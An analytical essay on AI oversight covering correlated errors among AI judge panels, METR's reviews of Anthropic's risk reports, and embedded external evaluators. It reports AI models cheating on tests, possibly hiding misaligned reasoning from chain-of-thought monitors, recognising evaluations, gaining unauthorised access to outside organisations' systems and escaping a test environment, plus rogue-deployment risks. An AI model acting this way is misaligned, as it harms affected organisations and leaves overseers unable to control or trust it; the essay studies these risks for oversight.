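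Discussion also affects how reliable a later vote is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who deliberate share the sources of their judgments, which makes each person better informed but the group less diverse. A company can get some of both benefits by recording each evaluator's verdict before and after the discussion, and asking anyone who changed their mind which evidence persuaded them.

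## How far AI judges make the same mistakes

Discussion is slow, so human evaluators can talk through only a small share of what a model writes. AI judges assess much of the rest because they are fast and cheap. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each answer. Doctors couldn't have provided all 12,000 scores, so the researchers used a jury of three AI models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

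The models on such a jury may have many of the same background assumptions, because the companies that developed them all train on large parts of the public internet, and probably in similar ways. The jury may therefore be less diverse than it looks, even though the companies are rivals and each model gives its score without seeing the others' scores.

The hope that models from different developers would correct one another owes much to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a panel of three small models, from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI, marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human annotators and 1 is perfect agreement, the panel scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on three sets of questions, while the much larger GPT-4 scored between 0.63 and 0.84. The panel also cost less than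 a seventh as much and showed less favouritism towards its own members' answers.

This is good evidence that three cheap judges can replace an expensive one, but weaker evidence for diversity. The panel barely beat its best member, and on one dataset Anthropic's model alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4's lowest score also rose from 0.63 to about 0.73 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink.

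### Higher marks for similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own. The common precaution of not letting a model grade its own answers therefore isn't enough.

A measure of similarity between models has to allow for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

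Nine AI judges then marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 per cent right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

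*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a judge marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong. Judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrate more accurate ones. Both problems matter for AI oversight, because a judge may overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging, and a company's newest model may be more capable than any available judge.

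Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 13 and 33 per cent. Some of the excess is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human students would often choose those too. But it is harder to explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to almost every question they both got wrong.

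Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies on both sets. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Replacing judges with more capable ones may therefore make a panel less diverse, even if each judge is better.

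### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine strong models from seven developers as judges. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9 per cent of them, whereas independent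 judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A company needs cases with known answers to find out which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer if it has none.

Choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer to 0.39. Each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined judges from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

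*SynthAVE* (2026) is more encouraging. It used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and instructions, to check product data for online shops. The panel beat each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a new family helped more than giving an existing judge new instructions.

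A different kind of AI judge doesn't necessarily make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make decisions. The developer of one decision model warns that it may read negations too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may be wrong for some of these problems. Still, no way of choosing among the 67 answers could have got them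 right. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one, and that the gains came from models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models.

### Why the measurements differ

Two other studies give very different correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed it. Three judges with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges.

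In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models with public weights judge whether claims were true, then checked which false claims each model accepted. The average correlation between models' errors on these claims was 0.25, which makes five judges equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Such equivalents are approximations, because the formula is for averaging scores with errors of equal size, and the correlations are averages over pairs that varied a good deal.

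| Study | Task | What it measured | Result | Approximate effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | How often two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 42% and 60% (chance: 13% and 33%) | – |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | Correlation of right-or-wrong errors | 0.39 | 2.2 from 9 judges |
| *SynthAVE* | Product data | Correlation of right-or-wrong errors | 0.36 | 2.6 from 21 judges |
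| Spiro | Forecasts | Correlation of forecast minus outcome | 0.77 | 1.2 from 3 judges |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | Correlation of errors on false claims | 0.25 | 2.5 from 5 judges |

Much of the gap between 0.77 and the rest may come from luck. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether a fair coin will land heads, and each independently says 40 or 60 per cent at random. They share no reasoning, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. Spiro's figure therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted as well as shared misjudgments. The three models did share some misjudgment, since all of them overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

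Uneven difficulty also raises correlations. If half the cases are so easy that no judge gets them wrong, and each judge is independently wrong on half of the others, the correlation over all the cases is 0.33. Kohli tested this explanation by shuffling each judge's errors among sentence pairs that people had found about equally contentious. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so what people find difficult explains little of the original correlation. Some pairs could still be harder than others for AI models for different reasons.

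The choice of models probably matters too, because more accurate models tend to share more errors. Kohli's judges were all fairly strong, while those in the study of false claims ranged from very small to very large.

The same set of answers can give different effective numbers, depending on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of sentences as Kohli. When answers were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes. Because people often disagree about these sentences, the researchers also measured how well the judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion, and found that they did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. A third measure, of how varied the judges' errors were, gave 4.2 to 6.5.

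A company that averages judges' scores needs to know how correlated the judges' errors are, while one looking for a hidden fault needs a figure like Chen's. The judges in these studies didn't assess whether a model was safe to release, so their results may not apply to that decision. Still, the figures make it unreasonable to assume that judges' errors are independent.

### Judges can disagree and still share an error

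The amount of disagreement among a panel's judges is not a reliable test of their independence, because it gives no information about an error they all share, as Afrin and Shihab proved. Averaging their judgments doesn't reduce that error either.

Suppose five judges score how dangerous a model is, and each judge's own error is typically 10 points. Their average will typically be off by about 4.5 points. If the judges also share an error of typically 8 points, the average will typically be off by about 9.2 points (the square root of 8² + 4.5²). They will still disagree exactly as much as before, because the shared error moves all their scores together.

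The three members of the jury that scored diagnoses shared an error of this sort. They agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of doctors. The researchers found this by comparing the jury's scores with 300 scores from doctors, and then used the doctors' scores to correct the jury.

Logic can reveal some shared errors without any human scores. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite separately, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both, they share an error, whichever claim is true. On three sets of claims, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2 to 11 per cent were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

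### Different training and different members

If judges share errors because they learned from the same data, training them on different data should help. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when it does in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. If an error comes from randomness in training, retraining on the same data can produce a judge that gets the case right, but fixing errors caused by gaps in the data may require more data.

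For example, suppose one case in a thousand involves a rare kind of deception, and a developer trains five judges on the same thousand cases. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data contain no example of it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), in which case none of the judges can learn to recognise it from them. If each judge has its own thousand cases, the chance that all five lack an example falls to 0.7 per cent. Pooling all 5,000 cases gives the same 0.7 per cent, and every judge then sees any example there is. The benefit therefore comes from collecting more cases rather than from giving each judge different ones.

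There is little direct evidence about this for large models. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small language models on different collections of text, and the models trained on one collection did better on a grammar test in all 20 matched comparisons. This suggests that training data affect what a model is good at, but the comparison didn't measure whether the models made the same mistakes.

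A company that can't retrain its judges can still choose them better. Choosing the most accurate judges tends to produce a panel whose members make many of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues took such panels and replaced at most two top-six judges in each with judges ranked 15th or lower. The variety of the panels' errors, measured as an effective number, rose by 25 to 56 per cent, and their accuracy rose slightly. This takes little work, though it requires a set of cases with human labels.

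Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict seems to help for a different reason. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using this activity. The proportion of false claims that two judges both accepted fell from 13.3 per cent with written verdicts to 9.1 per cent with probes. But the errors of two probes had a correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.25 for written verdicts. Probes on different models shared fewer errors because they made fewer, not because they were more independent. The study compared pairs of probes with pairs of written verdicts, so it does not show whether a probe and a written verdict would make a good pair.

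Greater accuracy also reduced shared mistakes more than mixing model families did. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that proportion rose slightly.

### Better evidence

The most effective remedy in these studies was to give the judges something to check a claim against. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, took true statements, changed a number in each, and showed them to three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Working from memory, the models unanimously accepted 15.9 per cent of the altered statements, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. This figure excludes statements that a stronger model had also failed to recognise as false. When the three judges received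 a trusted source, they never unanimously accepted a false statement.

That test was easy because the source directly contradicted the changed number. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number that every judge accepted fell from ten to none, although the individual judges' errors still had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.25. Larger models did worse from memory, unanimously accepting 21 of the 190.

Poor sources cause other mistakes. When a basic search program supplied the evidence, the judges still accepted few false claims, but they accepted only about 30 per cent of the true ones, compared with 60 per cent when they relied on memory. Sources can also distract judges from contradictions. When the judges had a source to compare statements with, a majority of them accepted 14 per cent of the statements that contradicted themselves, compared with only about 1 per cent when they had no source.

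Judges can check some claims in AI oversight this way. For example, they can compare "the model refused every request" with the transcripts. But they have no trusted source for checking "the model would also refuse outside a test", and background assumptions matter most for claims like this. New experiments may help test that claim, but having more judges read the same transcripts probably won't.

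### Human judges

People's errors appear to be less correlated than those of AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The effective-number formula converts this to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges. The estimate somewhat understates the human correlation, because human labels also determined which answer counted as correct. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but it comes from earlier research, not from the 568 questions the models answered.

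A company that reports that its AI judge "agrees with humans" has to say which humans, because agreement can differ greatly between groups of people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't just answering at random, but the experts' scores predicted theirs no better than the AI judge's did.

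People are too slow to replace AI judges, but they can check a sample of the judges' verdicts. Because people's own errors could be mistaken for errors the judges share, Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Where an exact test exists, as for a maths problem with a known answer, it is a good choice for one of the checks. Two good checks are harder to find for open-ended questions. When Afrin and Shihab compared two automated checks, the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where at least one of the checks must have been a poor guide to quality.

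## Criticism and response: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Whether an AI system is dangerous is an open-ended question, and the people who answer it usually work for the company that built the system. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic has published several since 2025 and has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review parts of them. METR read passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, questioned Anthropic's staff, and published its criticisms. These exchanges are a good place to look for what Longino calls uptake, which is when people change their beliefs in response to criticism.

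METR agreed every time that the risk was low or very low, so the exchanges don't test whether Anthropic would give up a conclusion it wanted to keep. They can still show whether criticism improved Anthropic's evidence and reasoning.

### A question about hidden reasoning

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in a way that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning the data that Anthropic uses to train its successors.

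Anthropic's case relied partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so if it had been plotting something, somebody would probably have seen signs of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that this assumes a model has to write down a bad motive before acting on it. Misaligned reasoning might instead be "instinctual", especially if training had taught the model to leave such thoughts unwritten.

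Training could teach this by accident. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating and only stop mentioning it. METR had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model this way. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

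This is the clearest case of uptake of criticism in the series. Anthropic had the facts, but the mistake lasted until METR, an outsider whose argument depended on the answer, asked for more detail. A curious insider could have caught it too, so the episode is better evidence for having a second reader than for having one with an unusual perspective.

An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review has 3 and 9, some of them new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original issues. METR credits Anthropic's revisions with addressing many of them. The objection about unwritten reasoning remained and slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still thought the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

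METR had to take Anthropic's word on many points. It planned to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also very low but not negligible. METR agreed again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but had doubts about the model's aims and abilities.

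Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6's aims came largely from artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise as tests. Anthropic hadn't examined in depth how often it did so or what difference that made. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in 5, though it hadn't checked the two in the same way.

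The evidence about the model's abilities came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, and all of them changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Even without pressure, following up only with the people who said yes could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Sixteen colleagues also provide less evidence than sixteen independent judges. If the correlation between their errors were 0.25, they would be equivalent to 3.4 independent judges, by the formula for the effective number of judges.

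METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR then withdrew six minor issues and two of its eight significant ones. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when they might also arise at other stages of training. The other was a request to spell out which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR reports that Anthropic made the revisions in response to its draft and their correspondence.

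Both of these objections were about how Anthropic had argued, and a company can often meet such objections by rewriting its report. METR kept its criticism of the survey and its objection that the model might recognise the tests. Answering the objection about the tests would have taken new experiments.

METR also revised its position, dropping three smaller objections after Anthropic answered them privately and downgrading a fourth. In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's skill at secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

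METR's agreement also relied on evidence from after the model's release. In its summary of the two versions of this review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to use that evidence to judge the model in March, but it couldn't have informed the decision in February about whether to release it.

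### A conclusion that may be right for the wrong reasons

Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. In May, METR gave its harshest verdict up to then, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism again concerned a staff survey. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

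METR's more important objection was to Anthropic's assumption about when the danger begins. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research before then. If AI doubled the speed of research, for instance, a company could make a year's progress in six months, and would have only six months, instead of a year, to find faults.

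Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. If a company would have written much the same argument about a dangerous model, a correct conclusion this time is no reason to trust its next one.

Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR also reviewed the expected changes. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* keeps its main criticism, that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

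### Agreement for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, covering the models' hidden abilities, their aims and the safeguards around them. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

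These statements are compatible, because a model can have bad aims and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. But it matters a lot which reason we rely on for thinking a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model has dangerous aims, the model is capable enough to act on them, and safeguards fail. The figures below are invented.

| | Company's estimate | Reviewer's estimate |
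|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous aims | 1% | 10% |
| It is capable enough | 20% | 0.5% |
| The safeguards fail | 5% | 20% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Risk if a later model is certainly capable enough** | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic and METR agree exactly about the present model, but their estimates for the later one differ by a factor of 40. METR's agreement in October is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's future models, which will presumably be more capable.

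This time METR exposed the assumption that the report's methods would have revealed a high risk if there had been one. An argument that the risk is low is reassuring only if that assumption holds, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that it did. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For Opus 4.6, by contrast, the withheld passages had made little difference to METR's conclusions.

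METR's October review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any of its conclusions. Readers can look for a response in Anthropic's next risk report.

METR spent more effort on the section about automated research, and published the results in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This comes closer to disputing a decision than any earlier review, since a warning threshold is meant to show when a company should start worrying.

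Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk in its accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so a third party's reading would be useful.

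### Which changes did METR cause?

Some changes in the August report followed METR's criticism but may not have been caused by it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research three months after METR complained that it had overlooked partial automation. After METR had raised the problem of evaluation awareness in two successive sabotage reviews, Anthropic also listed among the report's limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Longino would count this as a proper response, since it admits that an assumption could be false. But many other researchers were publishing evidence of evaluation awareness by then, and Anthropic might well have added the warning even if METR had not raised the problem.

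The rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" is even harder to credit to METR's reviews. METR had accepted "very low" for Opus 4.6 in March, and Anthropic said it raised the rating because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

METR did help bring one of those incidents to light, though not through criticism. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly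 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

So just having to show the records to an outsider led to a discovery. Merton would have expected something like this, since he thought scientists behave better when they know competent people will check their work.

The fourth incident is also relevant to METR's reasoning. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR trusted in March partly because weeks of public use had produced no major incident. The incident took place in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't prove METR wrong, but it shows that Anthropic could miss a serious incident for seven months. In 2025 METR had advised the company to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because finding none is more convincing after a thorough search.

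Anthropic has also found it easier to correct its statements than to fix the underlying problem. METR's 2025 review advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought and welcomed the steps the company proposed. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses part of the company's August 2026 report under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

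### Anthropic's own reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger also reviewed the 2025 pilot report from inside Anthropic, which published their review alongside METR's. METR had seen a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and it saw another for Opus 4.6. Agreement between METR and the internal reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if METR had not seen their work.

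Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and METR accepted that the assessment had found this. But METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Their disagreement was about how much the tests could have missed. One would hope for this kind of disagreement from an outsider, because people who have designed a test are probably slower to doubt that it works.

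The August report also includes a review by Claude. A Claude model may catch inconsistencies that tired people overlook, but it probably resembles the models under review more than almost any other reviewer would. METR had advised Anthropic to use several different language models when scanning training tasks for bad incentives, in case one missed something or colluded. This would probably help less than METR hoped, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. METR also recommended having people verify the models' judgments, which seems more valuable.

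### One critic and one company

Part of the case against relying on METR is that it is too similar to the people it reviews. Gyges (2026) answers *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees, and people who share friends and an office may well share background assumptions.

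Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure because of METR, so Gyges goes too far if "meaningful" means able to change anything. But the reviews list only the assumptions that METR noticed, so they can't reveal the ones that METR and Anthropic share. A critic from another background might have found those.

METR's reviews also cover only misalignment and automated research. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it was outside the sections METR reviewed.

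The series also doesn't show whether criticism makes verdicts more reliable. That depends on how much more often critics reverse wrong verdicts than right ones, and METR's reviews didn't reverse any. Anthropic chose to let METR review its reports, so its responses may be a poor guide to how a less willing company would behave.

Anthropic could estimate how many problems METR misses by giving its next report to a second reviewer who hasn't seen METR's findings. Suppose each reviewer finds eight significant problems, and four are the same. METR has then found half of the problems the second reviewer found, which suggests that it finds about half of all the problems. The total would be about sixteen, including four that neither reviewer noticed. If seven of the eight were the same, the estimated total would be about nine, with almost none missed. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations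 in much the same way. The method assumes that the two reviewers' findings are independent, so if the reviewers tend to miss the same problems, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Anthropic should therefore choose a competent second reviewer who is as different from METR as possible.

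## Which outside evaluators are admitted, and on what terms

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and it will choose any second reviewer too. A company that picks its own critics can influence which of its assumptions they question, even if it never tells them what to write. Three of Longino's conditions help show how much influence AI companies have: venues (where criticism can appear), public standards (what critics can appeal to) and tempered equality (who gets a hearing, and how they can lose it).

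### How outsiders got inside

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested finished models through an external interface, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't see if they can only talk to the model.

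*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts to go further. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

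In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access soon after.

### The Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every leading AI company to embed evaluators, and set at least five conditions for the results to be credible:

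- The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
- The company embeds several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms. The company can redact only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
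- Evaluators have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter's request for differing viewpoints is close to what Longino wanted, mainly because it includes reporting disagreements. If the company lets a lone dissenter publish, other people can examine reasons that a joint summary might leave out. However, the letter asks for differing expertise "across a range of priority risk areas", and a company could provide that by giving each organisation a separate subject, which would leave them little to disagree about.

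The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, and these organisations stand to gain work if companies embed more evaluators. This interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, but companies are unlikely to regard them as neutral.

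The signatories offer AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Evaluators can point to terms in the standard that others have accepted when they negotiate, and outsiders can use it to see where an agreement falls short. But adopting it doesn't guarantee everything the letter asks for. METR's report on four companies counts as an early adoption, and METR admits that its arrangement was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

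### Should evaluators test claims or look for trouble?

A standard for access doesn't settle what evaluators should do with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

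1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Its reasoning would be detectable.

This is a good way to meet Longino's condition of public standards, because everyone knows in advance what would count against the company. One confirmed attempt during internal use would falsify the third claim.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not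 their judgment, and could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

The disagreement is partly about who sets the agenda. An evaluator who only tests claims about subversion has no reason to look for a gap in a filter against biological weapons. But an open-ended investigation has no obvious end, and a company can dismiss an awkward result by saying the evaluator asked an odd question. A company with several evaluators can have some test claims and others investigate more freely. OpenAI has roughly done this, with Apollo testing claims and METR setting its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

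### What the companies have granted

METR ran its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, before any of the September promises. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give the main terms of the later arrangements.

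| Arrangement | Access and scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March 2026 | Each company's best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about monitoring; risk of rogue deployments | Companies could remove or anonymise their own private information | No company could block the report, but any could leave the exercise unannounced |
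| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access for a team of six; risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto |
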